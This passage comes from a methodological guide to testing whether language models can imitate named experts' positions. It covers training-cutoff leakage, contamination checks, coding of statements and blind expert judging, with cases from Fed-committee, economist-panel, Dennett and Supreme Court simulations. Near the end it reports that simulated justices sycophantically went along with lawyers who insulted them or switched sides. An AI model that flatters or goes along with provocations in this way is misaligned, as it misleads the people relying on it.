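To check whether the instruction worked, Wu and colleagues asked each simulated person about six major events, shortly before and after each one. Almost nobody knew of an event beforehand, and 98% to 100% knew of it afterwards. The exceptions were the 5% who knew of the invasion of Iraq a month early, the 5% who said in August 2008 that Lehman Brothers had declared bankruptcy, and the 5% who said in January 2020 that COVID-19 had been declared a pandemic. Wu and colleagues suggest that news coverage before the events explains these answers.

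That explanation doesn't quite work, because a month before Lehman went bankrupt, coverage could have told a household that it was in trouble but not that it had already gone bankrupt. Later slides for Wu, Xi and Xie's *LLM Survey Framework* date COVID-19 to January 2020 but show 5% already aware of it in December 2019, two months before the disease had that name.

A bigger problem than the few early answers is that the check only measures whether the simulated person admits to knowing about an event. A model can answer that correctly just by remembering the event's date, so better memory makes the check easier to pass. When answering as of August 2008, the model could deny all knowledge of Lehman's collapse and still give an inflation forecast that reflects the crisis.

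Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, examined the forecasts themselves. They gave the model an interest rate, a growth rate and an inflation rate, told it to use no knowledge from after (for instance) May 2002, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the date as May 2005, when those figures were real, and the other gave the same figures with the date February 2030. A model that follows the instruction should give the same range of forecasts in both cases, because it has the same figures and may not use knowledge of either year.

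Eliseev and Seleznev generated 100 forecasts with each version for 80 different dates, using three models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download: Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three failed. A model could fail without using later knowledge, because it might treat 2030 differently for harmless reasons or mistake the forecast date for the knowledge limit. Eliseev and Seleznev also compared several future dates with each other and mostly found much smaller differences, which partly rules out the first explanation. They did not test GPT-4.1 or the household prompt, so the method of Wu and colleagues might still pass, but the event check can't establish that.

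Wu and colleagues also point to agreement with real people. The effect of telling simulated households about past inflation correlated at 0.62 with the effect on real ones. The correlation was 0.71 for the Fed's inflation target and −0.24 for the Fed's own forecast. Over the longer period, simulated expectations correlated at 0.84 with a University of Michigan survey. But the Michigan results have been public for decades, and the experiment with real people ended before OpenAI released GPT-4.1, so recall could account for some of the agreement. A date-restricted prompt is a reasonable way to get ideas about what an economist might have said in 2008, but a match with her actual statements is poor evidence that the simulation will work on something new.

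### Preparing a clean test

The analyst should start with the developer's stated training cutoff for the exact model version she will use, and treat it as approximate. Eliseev and Seleznev avoid the term because they find it too vague. In the Federal Reserve study, the model's errors roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff, perhaps because people had not yet written much about those months. Crane and colleagues add that facts from after the cutoff can enter a model by accident, or through the people who help refine it after its main training.

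The release date is safer, and it's the only usable date when the developer doesn't disclose a cutoff. If a company published a model's weights in August 2026, they can't contain the laureates' letter of September 2026, whatever cutoff the documentation gives. But if she uses the release date, she can't use any position that experts stated between the cutoff and the release.

This argument fails if the model changes after its release. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, run on the company's servers, and users don't have the weights. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, cited by Ludwig and colleagues, found that the same prompts to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month, with no announced change. The analyst should request a dated version of the model, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues did, and record when she ran each question. If she can, she should save the simulated answers before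 the experts state their positions, so that no later update can affect those answers.

She also has to turn off web search, including any that a chat product runs automatically. If she supplies documents, she should freeze the collection and check every date, because someone may have edited a page after the date printed on it. A search engine limited to earlier dates can still reveal later information by returning edited pages or ranking old ones by what later became important.

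Cutting off all new information also has a drawback, because a model has much more background information on a 2015 debate than on one that began after its release. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that this difference alone can make past accuracy a poor guide to future accuracy. Giving the model a fixed set of dated background articles can fill some of the gap.

Next, the analyst can test whether the model can reproduce the answers from its training data. She can drop the persona and ask directly how Acemoglu voted in a particular poll, or give the model the first half of his published comment and ask it to finish. A correct yes or no is weak evidence of recall, since guesses are often right. The exact wording of a comment and the confidence score that Clark Center economists attach to each vote are much harder to guess. She should try several phrasings and include some questions from after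 the model's release date, to see how often it guesses right without having read the answer.

A probe can show that the model has seen an answer, but it can't rule this out, because a different phrasing might still get the model to produce the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore warn against deleting the questions that a model recognises and treating the rest as unseen.

Finally, she must keep the real experts' answers out of the next model's training data. Companies may train on what users type, and Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers may have exposed 263 test sets to OpenAI this way. She should keep the answers on her own computer and do the scoring there.

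### Open data and models trained to a fixed date

Publishing a model's weights gives the analyst a version that won't change, but doesn't show what data it was trained on. Meta, for example, has released the weights of its Llama models but not their training data. A few developers publish both, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. The analyst can then search the data for the economist's name, the question and obvious paraphrases. If she finds his answer, she drops the question. If she finds nothing, she has much better evidence that the model hasn't seen his answer than a failed recall probe would give her, though she could still miss an indirect report of what he thinks.

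Other researchers train models only on text up to a set date. Ludwig and colleagues mention series of such models built by Sarkar and by He and co-authors. If the texts are dated correctly, a model whose training text ends in 2007 can't know about Lehman's bankruptcy, so it could answer a simulated 2008 survey without being told to forget later events.

However, these models are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones because repeated training is so expensive, according to Eliseev and Seleznev. If a small date-limited model imitates an economist badly and a large commercial one imitates her well on the same old questions, the analyst, who will presumably want to use the large model, can't tell whether it is more capable or was trained on the answers.

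For most policy work, the firmest evidence comes from running downloaded weights on positions that experts stated after the weights came out. If the analyst intends to use a closed model, she should test that model, since a good score for OLMo doesn't show that the closed model would do well. She then has to rely on the company's account of what she is running, unless she saved the simulated answers before the experts stated their positions.

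### Positions that were public before publication

Even when a model's release date is certain, the model may have seen the answer to a question, because an author's view often becomes public before the date on the publication. For example, the current version of the paper by Lopez-Lira and colleagues is dated 15 December 2025, but the first version dates from 15 April, and Crane and colleagues cited it in June. Anyone who used the December version to test a model released in September would have counted its main argument as new, although it had been public for five months when the model was released.

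An expert's position can also become public before it is published, through talks, slides, testimony, interviews or leaked drafts. Acemoglu had discussed the California proposal by February, seven months before he signed the letter. The analyst should therefore date each position by its earliest public trace. She won't find every trace, since the model's developer may have collected material that no search engine shows her, such as the automatic transcript of a seminar recording.

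Unpublished material reduces this risk. Ludwig and colleagues accept confidential documents as unseen by the model, provided that the researcher can credibly establish where they came from and that nobody released them. The best material is probably experts' answers to the analyst's own private questionnaire, although an expert may have already said the same thing in public, such as on a podcast.

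It isn't always obvious what counts as a leak. A model that infers from Acemoglu's books that he will worry about the political power of billionaires is doing what a simulation should do, but one that repeats what he said about this proposal in February is mostly recalling. Many cases fall between these two, and no formula can classify them. The analyst can record the closest earlier statement for each question before she sees any simulated answers, and report the score separately for questions where the expert had already strongly hinted at the answer. The record also shows which experts merely repeat old views after the cutoff.

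## Testing against positions published after the cutoff

Suppose the analyst uses positions published after the training cutoff to test how well a model released in August 2026 answers as Acemoglu and nineteen other economists on a list of tax proposals. Even if those positions are absent from the training data, she can spoil the test through the questions she asks, the statements she collects and the way she interprets them.

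### Running the test

The researcher first freezes the model, the prompt, the settings and any documents the model will read. She should file each document under the date on which the public could first read it, which may be years after the date on its first page. In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) simulated 17 members of the Federal Open Market Committee and let each simulation look up the member's past speeches, testimony and remarks in meetings. The Fed releases its meeting transcripts after five years. When the transcripts were filed under the date of the meeting instead, a simulation of a 2022 meeting could read remarks from 2020 that were still secret, and the share of correct predictions rose from 69% to 75%.

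Next, for each economist and proposal, she records the predicted answer, its probability and the result of every run, and gives a copy to someone who can vouch for the date. Many of these predictions will never be tested, because she can't know which proposals the economists will discuss. If she has downloaded the model's weights, she can instead wait for the economists' statements and then question the unchanged model. But whoever writes the questions must then work from the text of each bill, without having read the economists' reactions. Otherwise, they might write a question like "Would you sign a letter endorsing Proposition 40?", which reveals the answer because they would think to ask it only after learning that the economist had signed one.

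The analyst should use a fixed rule to decide which later statements count. The rule lists the people, outlets, dates and minimum length, and she includes every statement that meets it. If she searches freely, she will probably pick out the statements that agree with her predictions. Helm and Dassori used a rule of this kind to collect their source texts. It specifies the official archives, requires evidence that the committee member was the speaker, and excludes speeches shorter than 400 characters, interviews, social media and academic papers. They report that two of the nineteen members are missing, one because a website blocked automated access and the other because the new appointee had no published record, so readers can judge whether these gaps matter.

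Economists seldom answer on a five-point scale, so somebody has to turn "I would much rather see a land tax" into an answer. Two people should do this separately, following a written guide. They shouldn't see the simulated answers or, where possible, the economist's name, since a coder who knows Acemoglu's politics may read them into an ambiguous sentence. They also need a code for statements that don't answer the question. Cohen's kappa measures how well they agree:

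κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If they agree on 85% of the statements and chance alone would give 50%, κ is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. A value near zero means the statements are too vague, or the guide too loose, for the test to be worth scoring.

A language model could code far more statements, but it may share the simulation's mistakes, so people should recode a sample. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) did this for an easier task, screening short biographies. Two people rated 50 of them, and agreement between the human and model ratings (κ) ranged from 0.61 to 0.81. No one should open the file of predictions or compute the scores until the coding is finished.

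### Repeated, extended and reversed positions

Many of the later statements will only repeat old views, which a model can get right from memory. The analyst should therefore sort them into three groups, using the closest earlier statement that she recorded for each question:

- **Repeated:** the expert gives the same answer to the same question as before the cutoff.
- **Extended:** the expert takes a position on a proposal that she had not addressed.
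- **Reversed:** the expert contradicts her earlier answer to the same question.

Only extended and reversed positions test more than memory. An overall score can hide poor results on both, as in this invented test of 60 statements:

| Answers matched | Repeated (40) | Extended (15) | Reversed (5) | All (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 37 | 9 | 1 | 47 |
| Last known position | 40 | 8 | 0 | 48 |

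The simulation matched 78% of the positions overall, but only 10 of the 20 that required more than recall. Repeating the last known position matched eight of those 20, so the simulation did better by only two.

The sorting also needs a written rule, because one statement can fit several categories. Acemoglu's signature on the September letter looks like a reversal beside his Clark Center comment, in which he preferred estate taxes. It looks like an extension if the coder treats Proposition 40 as a new proposal, and it may be a repeat because he had discussed the proposal in February. The coders should sort the statements before they see the simulated answers. Otherwise, they may be tempted to label the ones the model got wrong as "reversed", where everybody expects a low score.

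Genuine changes of mind are the hardest to test, mainly because they are rare. If economists reversed one position in twenty, the analyst would need 400 statements to find 20 reversals. A simulation can also catch reversals just by predicting too many. In Helm and Dassori's results for the whole committee, the decision differed from the previous one at seven of 32 meetings. The simulation got two of these seven right, while repeating the previous decision got none. But the simulation was also wrong at five of the 25 meetings where the decision stayed the same. The analyst should always report such false alarms alongside the reversals the simulation caught.

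An expert may give a new answer without having changed her opinion. A committee member who votes to raise interest rates in March and to hold them in June may be applying the same rule after inflation has fallen. A model whose training data ends the previous August can't predict that change reliably unless the prompt contains the new facts. Helm and Dassori put current inflation, unemployment and interest rates at the top of each question. Without those figures, their simulation's accuracy fell from 69% to 59%, and its index of how strongly the members favoured higher rates stopped tracking the committee's decisions. An analyst can supply a similar briefing for each tax proposal, as long as it leaves out what the economists said about the proposal.

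### Experts choose when to speak

Experts tend to publish on a topic when they have strong views about it. An economist who finds Proposition 40 outrageous writes an article about it, while a colleague who finds it slightly worse than the alternatives writes nothing. The later statements will therefore contain more strong opinions than a survey of the same people would, and more about topics in the news. A simulation that exaggerates everybody's views could do well on them. Petitions are worse because they record only one side. Six laureates signed the letter, but the analyst can't tell whether a laureate who didn't sign opposed the tax, hadn't read the letter or never received it.

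She can partly correct for this by reporting, for each expert, how many of the listed proposals drew a statement. She can also send a short private questionnaire to everyone on her list, which will reach some who stayed silent in public. A standing panel is better because someone else chooses the questions and every member gets all of them. Even so, 17.9% of potential answers on the Clark Center's panels are "no opinion" or abstentions.

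### Fifteen models and the Clark Center panels

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) used these polls to compare language models with real economists. They collected 45,983 answers that 179 economists gave to 885 questions between November 2011 and January 2026, then put the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They prompted each model to answer as "an expert academic economist", choose one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", explain it in a sentence or two and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the panel's most common answer.

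The match rates ranged from 45.2% for xAI's Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Individual economists matched their own panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models did better than the average panellist. But a high match rate doesn't show that a model answers like a real economist, because a model that always gave the most common answer would score 100%, and almost no real economist would answer like that. The models chose "agree" 59.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the economists. Gürdal and Torul don't report how often "agree" was the most common answer, which is the score a model would get by agreeing with everything.

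Economists answered "strongly agree" in 13.1% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the models. The near-match score doesn't reflect this difference. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 96.6% on that score but only 58.9% on exact matches. The difference between agreement and strong agreement matters to an analyst who wants to know whether an economist will campaign for a tax or just tolerate it.

Gürdal and Torul suspected that the models held stronger views than their answers showed. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a sample justification for each of the five possible answers to every question, then measured which one each model's own reasoning most resembled. By this measure, "strongly agree" rose to 22.3%, but exact matches with the panels fell to between 28.5% and 38.3%. The models' reasoning may be more extreme than their votes, as Gürdal and Torul conclude, but the measure may also be a noisy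 way to turn a sentence into an answer. Having people code the same sentences would have helped to settle this, but Gürdal and Torul didn't do that.

Gürdal and Torul found larger errors on the questions that divided the economists. The models' errors also grew slightly over the years, but about 74% of that trend disappeared once they accounted for how much the economists disagreed and how many were uncertain. They conclude that models fail on contested questions, whether recent or not. Their scoring makes part of this unavoidable. If 40% of a panel agrees and the rest splits among the other answers, a model that reproduces a typical dissenter's views counts as wrong. The result still matters for a post-cutoff test, because a fall in accuracy after the cutoff may just mean that the newer questions divided economists more.

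All 15 models also matched the panels less often on policy questions than on factual ones, by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points. A keyword search had sorted the questions into 134 about what somebody should do and 751 about what is true. An analyst who tests a simulation on factual economics and then uses it for tax advice will probably overestimate how well it matches experts.

The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were correct. Grok 4.1, which had the lowest match rate, gave an average confidence of 8.4 out of 10. Even in the model with the widest gap, confidence was only 0.57 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Gürdal and Torul also treated confidence as a probability, so that 8 out of 10 meant 80%, and computed Brier scores. Thirteen of the models did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. This test is rather harsh,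 though, because the models had not been asked for the probability of matching the panel.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Most of these questions were public before the models' cutoffs, so the match rates could owe a lot to memory. Gürdal and Torul checked this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares results just before and just after a threshold. If a model relies on remembered answers, its error should jump when the questions pass its cutoff. The usual regression is:

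error = a + J × after + b × days + c × (after × days)

Here "days" is the time between the cutoff and the poll, negative for earlier polls, and "after" is 1 for polls after the cutoff and 0 for earlier ones. The terms with b and c allow the error to drift on each side of the cutoff, and J is the jump in error at the cutoff. The method assumes that nothing else, such as how divisive the questions are, changes on that date.

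Gürdal and Torul ran this test on two models, using polls from up to a year and a half on either side of the cutoff. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the error jumped by 0.213 steps on the five-point scale (p = 0.028, meaning that if there were no real jump, one at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time). For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the estimate was −0.053 (p = 0.664), indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that some models may generalise to new questions while others depend on their training data.

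The evidence for that contrast is weak. The p-values imply a 95% interval for Claude of about −0.29 to 0.19, so Claude's error could have jumped by nearly as much as the estimate for Gemini. The estimated difference between the models is about 0.27, plus or minus 0.31 if the two estimates are independent, so that interval also includes zero. Gürdal and Torul warn that failing to find a jump doesn't prove that Claude generalises. A model's knowledge also fades gradually before its cutoff, which could hide a jump.

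Both models date from 2024. Gürdal and Torul left out newer ones because too few polls had appeared since their cutoffs, a problem that affects every test of a current model. The prompt described an economist in general, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the panel's most common one, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence of how well a model can answer as Acemoglu.

### Simulated forecaster surveys

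Surveys of professional forecasters avoid much of the coding problem, since the answers are numbers and the same survey is repeated every quarter. When Hansen and colleagues simulated the US survey for 1999 to 2023, the simulated median forecasts of economic growth and unemployment were more accurate than the real ones in 63% to 81% of the rounds. For 2024, after the model's training data ended, the results were mixed, and the real median was often more accurate. The best simulated forecaster still tended to beat the best real one, but over four quarters the best of several dozen forecasters may just be the luckiest. Memory may have helped the model in the earlier rounds, which would explain the weaker results in 2024, but four quarters are too few to tell.

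Iadisernia and Camassa simulated the European Central Bank's survey of forecasts for inflation, core inflation (which excludes food and energy), growth and unemployment. They took 2,368 descriptions of economists from a public collection of artificial biographies and had GPT-4o answer as each economist in 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025. The last six rounds, from the first quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, came after the model's cutoff, which they give as October 2023 in the text and October 2022 in the reference list.

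In those rounds, they could score forecasts for the current and the following year. The simulated median had the smaller error in four of the eight comparisons, the real panel had the smaller error in two, and two were tied. The real panel's largest advantage was on current-year inflation, where its error was 0.01 percentage points and the simulation's was 0.10. Accuracy was roughly the same as for the years before the cutoff, which suggests that GPT-4o was relying on more than memory.

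The six rounds provide less evidence than six independent tests would, because all four rounds of 2024 forecast the same annual inflation figure. Yet Iadisernia and Camassa mark every difference in win rates as significant at the 1% level. Six rounds alone could not produce that result, since a simulation with even odds in each round would win all six by luck one time in 64, or 1.6% of the time. They presumably counted the thousands of simulated forecasters as separate trials, although those forecasters gave nearly identical answers.

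The personas made little or no difference to accuracy. Iadisernia and Camassa ran the survey another 100 times per round without biographies, and the average error changed by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). When Hansen and colleagues removed the personal details from their prompts, errors for economic growth rose by 4% to 15%, but across all the variables most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Hansen and colleagues described real people, whereas the European personas were invented, which may explain the difference.

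The panel's earlier answers mattered much more. Both studies put the previous round's median forecasts in the prompt. In the US study, leaving out the current economic data but keeping those medians raised the growth forecast errors by 8% to 37%. Leaving out both raised them by 53% to 757%. A model that has read the panel's last forecast can come close to the next one by changing very little. Iadisernia and Camassa don't report the obvious baseline, which is how well copying the previous median unchanged would have done, so it isn't clear what their 2,368 simulated economists added.

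These results also mainly measure accuracy, since both studies scored the post-cutoff forecasts against what happened in the economy. Neither could check a simulated person against the real one, because the US survey publishes individual answers without names and the European simulation had no real individuals to match. To measure fidelity, an analyst would check whether the simulated median in each new round was closer to the panel's median than the panel's median from the previous round was.

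### Simulated rate committees

In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) achieved the highest score for a simulated committee. They had GPT-4o play three types of Fed policymaker who read economic data and regional reports, discuss the options and vote. Their best version predicted 93.75% of the interest-rate decisions in 2023 and 2024.

The system's 93.75% accuracy means it got 15 of 16 meetings right. In its one error, it predicted the right direction but was off by a quarter of a percentage point. The committee left rates unchanged at nine of the meetings, so always predicting no change would have scored 56.25%. Two other versions of the system each got 14 right on the same 16 meetings, so the best score of the three may be partly luck.

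Hou and colleagues don't state the model's cutoff. If it was October 2023, as it was for the versions of GPT-4o in other studies, the Fed had already held six of the 16 meetings by then, including all four at which it raised rates. In the ten meetings after that cutoff, it held rates seven times and cut them three times. Always predicting no change would have got seven of the ten right. Predicting a repeat of the previous decision would have got nine, missing only the first cut, in September 2024. The simulation got all ten, one more than predicting a repeat.

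For that meeting, the system also used financial-market odds for each outcome from two days before. By then, traders have usually worked out what the Fed will do. Hou and colleagues compare their system with an earlier simulation and two statistical models, but not with picking the outcome traders thought most likely. They argue that their system doesn't depend on remembered decisions because it reasons from current data, but a score on old meetings can't establish this.

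A similar system did much worse on a harder set of meetings. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) had seven copies of GPT-4o mini debate each decision, with assigned leanings from strongly in favour of higher rates to strongly in favour of lower ones. They chose 60 meetings from 2000 to 2025, leaving out those in long runs of identical decisions, which they considered too easy. The simulation got 31 right, one more than it would have by always predicting no change. It identified 11 of the 30 rate changes but wrongly predicted a change at ten of the 30 meetings where rates didn't change. Most of the meetings took place before the model's cutoff, so the predictions were poor even though the training data could have included those answers.

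Helm and Dassori's simulation, which based its personas on real members rather than types, got 22 of 32 decisions right between 2022 and 2025. Always predicting no change would have got 15 right, and repeating the previous decision would have got 25. The simulation missed all six rate cuts. On the meetings after the model's training data ended in late 2023, it did no better than always predicting no change. The number of personas hardly mattered, since a version that used only the simulated chair also got 22 right.

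Helm and Dassori put more weight on timing. Their index had a correlation of 0.42 with the interest rate at the same meeting and 0.84 with the rate eight meetings later, so it may help predict where rates are heading. That could be useful to an investor, but it doesn't show whether any simulated member held the real member's views.

### Tests on named individuals

No published study appears to have tested a 2026 model on positions that named experts first stated after its cutoff. Helm and Dassori come fairly close, since they simulated real committee members and published in July 2026, but they used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and scored the committee's decisions rather than the members' votes. The simulated members sounded distinct enough that a classifier could tell which of the 17 members an answer was supposed to come from 48% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. But when they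 were asked directly how they would vote, their votes produced the correct committee decision at only 17 of the 32 meetings.

To check general leanings, they also ranked the simulations from most to least inclined to raise rates and compared the order with the members' reputations in the press. The rank correlation was 0.63, but averaging the members' past statements, without generating any answers, gave the same correlation. The reputations are based on the same public record as the simulations, so at best this check tests whether the simulations repeat positions the members had already taken.

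Legislators offer many more dated positions than economists because they vote on named bills. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) describes simulations of individual members built from their Twitter posts, and uses them to predict votes and estimate who might break with their party. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) gave each simulated legislator a sample of 20 earlier votes and tested it on later ones. This keeps the test votes out of the legislator's profile, but they may still have been in the model's training data. Legislators are also poor stand-ins for academics because they have party leaders to follow.

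Gürdal and Torul had the material for a better test. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer all 885 questions as Acemoglu, as John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution and as Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley. The simulated Cochrane and Saez differed by at least three steps on 24% of the questions, so the personas clearly changed the answers. But Gürdal and Torul used the three personas only as reference points for placing the other models politically, and report no comparison with the real economists' votes. The polls they used end in January 2026, too early to include many questions from after that model's cutoff. An analyst could run the missing test by saving a simulated Acemoglu's answers before each new poll and comparing them with his later votes. The polls average about 62 questions a year, so she would need to simulate more than one economist to get a useful result quickly.

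## Asking real experts to judge blind

It may take years for experts to publish enough new positions to test a simulation against. If some experts will cooperate, an analyst can collect answers in a week or two. She asks each expert and the matching simulation the same questions, mixes the answers, and has people who know the expert's work, rather than a second language model, judge them blind.

### What the judges do

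Judges can try to pick the expert's answer out of several. This design has a known chance rate, since a judge who guesses among five answers will be right 20% of the time. Judges can also compare two answers and choose the more realistic one. This lets researchers rank many simulations, although realism is a vaguer standard than whether the expert wrote the answer.

Another option is to have judges rate each answer, say from "not at all like her" to "exactly like her", which shows how bad the bad answers are. The expert's own answers have to be rated too, because judges rarely give even those the top rating.

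The person being simulated can also judge. Acemoglu knows better than anyone whether he would endorse a given paragraph about wealth taxes, but he will recognise an answer he wrote last week. The analyst can avoid this problem by leaving out Acemoglu's own answers, mixing the simulated ones with other economists' answers to the same questions, and asking him which he would endorse. He may still be too generous to a fluent paragraph that is close to his view, so he should write down his own position before reading the answers.

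All of these designs need new questions and newly written answers. If the analyst takes the real answer from a book, a well-read judge may recognise the passage, and the model may reproduce it. The expert and the model should also get the same neutrally worded questions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that swapping one contested term for another reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched comparisons for models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2% for closed ones. A simulation asked about a "billionaire tax" might therefore disagree with an economist asked about a "wealth tax" only because the terms differ.

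### The Dennett experiment

The fullest blind test of a model imitating a named expert used GPT-3, which is now several generations old. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned it on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who supplied the files. They sent him ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, and he wrote new answers of 40 to 122 words. The model then answered each question four times.

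The researchers kept the first four usable machine answers to each question, rather than choosing those that sounded most like Dennett. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence. For one question, getting four answers took 22 attempts. To hide superficial clues, they cut each machine answer at the first full stop after it reached roughly the length of Dennett's, and made the quotation marks and dashes uniform.

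Three groups tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five and then rated all five from 1 to 5. The first group was 25 experts nominated by Dennett or Strasser, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of Dennett's work. The second was 302 readers of a philosophy blog, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy. The third was 98 ordinary participants recruited online, most of whom hadn't heard of Dennett. This third group looked for the answer by "the actual human philosopher" and rated how much each answer resembled what such a person might say.

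| Judges | Correct (chance = 20%) | Rating of Dennett's answers | Rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Blog readers | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the experts to get at least 80% right. The experts got 51%, partly because of an accidental clue in two questions about fellow philosophers, David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor. Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", whereas the model mostly used surnames, and some judges noticed. The experts did best on those two questions, getting 80% and 76% right, compared with 44% on the other eight.

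The model had not simply copied its training texts. A plagiarism checker found no matching passages, and a search for shared strings of six or more words found 21, mostly stock phrases and book titles.

### Correcting for guesses

Some of the correct choices were lucky. Suppose that a judge either recognises the real answer, with probability k, or guesses evenly among all m answers. Then:

share correct = k + (1 − k) / m

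k = (share correct − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

For the Dennett experts, k is (0.51 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 39%. The 95% interval for their score gives a k between 27% and 50%. Schwitzgebel and colleagues expected a score of 80%, which would have meant recognition in 75% of cases. The same formula gives 35% for the blog readers and 5% for the ordinary participants. Without the two questions where the first names gave away the answer, the experts' k falls to 30%.

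But the guesses weren't spread evenly. On the question about free will, 11 of the 25 experts chose the same machine answer, one chose another and none chose a third. Judges who can rule out bad answers will do better than 20% without recognising anything. If every expert had ruled out three of the machine answers and picked at random between the remaining two answers, they would have scored about 50%, and the formula would have given a recognition rate of 38%. An attractive wrong answer can make the rate too low. On a question about whether robots can have beliefs, only five experts chose Dennett's answer, so the formula gives zero recognition, even though some of the five may have known it was his. The 39% is useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options, but it doesn't measure how often experts recognised Dennett's answer.

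The test is also a poor measure of the typical machine answer, because the best of the four can fool a judge. The experts never chose nine of the 40 machine answers, and they gave those nine an average rating of 1.68. An analyst who asks such a model one question and takes the first reply would get an answer like those nine more than a fifth of the time.

### Who should judge, and what to hide from them

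A judge needs to know the target's views. One machine answer called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Ordinary participants rated it 3.59, above their average for Dennett's own answers, while the experts rated it 1.20. Very deep knowledge may add less. The experts beat the blog readers by only 0.27 questions out of ten, although with so few experts the true advantage could be as large as 1.1. For a simulated Acemoglu, suitable judges would be economists who have read a good deal of his work, haven't discussed the proposals with him and didn't help build the simulation.

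Judges also react to style, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found with short literary passages in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). Three AI models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors. Then 28 of these writers and 516 other college-educated readers compared pairs of imitations, one human and one machine, and chose the one closer to the author's style. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained writers chose the machine's version about 29% of the time, going by the reported odds, and the other readers chose it about half the time. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the other readers did (κ of 0.58, compared with 0.10).

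After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, the trained writers chose the machine's version 74% of the time. The fine-tuning had removed clichés and other habits of machine prose, and an automatic detector flagged only 3% of passages as machine-written, down from 97%. A judge looking for clichés may therefore reject a simulated economist whose position is right, or accept a fine-tuned one whose position is wrong.

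Matching the length and punctuation won't remove these habits, and cutting an answer to length can leave it incomplete. The free-will answer that 11 experts preferred to Dennett's says there are different types of freedom, gives one example and stops. It never says whether people have free will, while Dennett answered that they do.

### Simulated Supreme Court justices

More recently, *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) simulated the questions that US Supreme Court justices ask during oral argument, so that lawyers could practise answering them. The simulator receives the facts of a case, the legal question, the conversation so far and the name of the justice who speaks next, and generates what that justice says. Some versions used only a prompt. Others, which the paper calls agents, could also search the case files and look up each justice's voting record.

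The judges were law students and graduate students working on AI and law. They saw pairs of possible remarks by the justice and either chose the more realistic one or marked the pair as a tie or as both bad. The eight simulators and the real transcript each appeared in 152 comparisons. A win counted as one point and a tie as half a point.

| Source of the remark | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, agent | 55.6% |
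| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompt | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt | 49.3% |
| The real justice | 41.1% |
| The other four simulators | 21.4% to 40.1% |

These scores cover comparisons with all the other sources, so 55.6% isn't how often Gemini beat the real justice. When the students judged both sides of a pair to be bad, both sides got a loss. Without those pairs, the real justices score 47% and the Gemini agent 66%. The 152 comparisons are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each source had eight opponents at every moment in a hearing, so the students must have judged only 19 moments.

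Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperform real justices. A justice sometimes only remarks on procedure, while the simulators always probe the lawyer's case, so the students may have preferred the more interesting question. The students had also never argued before an appellate court, and a lawyer who had faced these justices might have chosen differently.

Other checks found faults that the votes didn't reveal. In one set, the lawyer insulted the court, baited the justice politically or argued for the other side. A real justice would presumably object to all three. The best simulators objected to the insults less than 40% of the time, and every simulator objected to the other two less than 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or go along with whoever it is talking to. The students' votes couldn't have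 shown much of this, because the students judged ordinary exchanges in which nobody provoked the justice. Some students did comment, though, that one Gemini version was too cooperative.

The size of the problem is less certain because Zhang and colleagues used another language model to identify objections. In one reply they print as an example of sycophancy, the simulated justice restates the government's position and asks the lawyer, "Is that still your position?" That looks like a fair challenge to a lawyer who has just changed sides.

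The simulators also asked a narrow range of questions. Most fell into one or two categories, such as criticism of the lawyer's argument, and almost none were jokes or points made for another justice's benefit. A student who sees one remark at a time can't tell that the previous twenty were of the same kind. People judging a simulated economist should therefore read a batch of answers together. A few of the questions should misstate the economist's views, to test whether the simulation corrects them.

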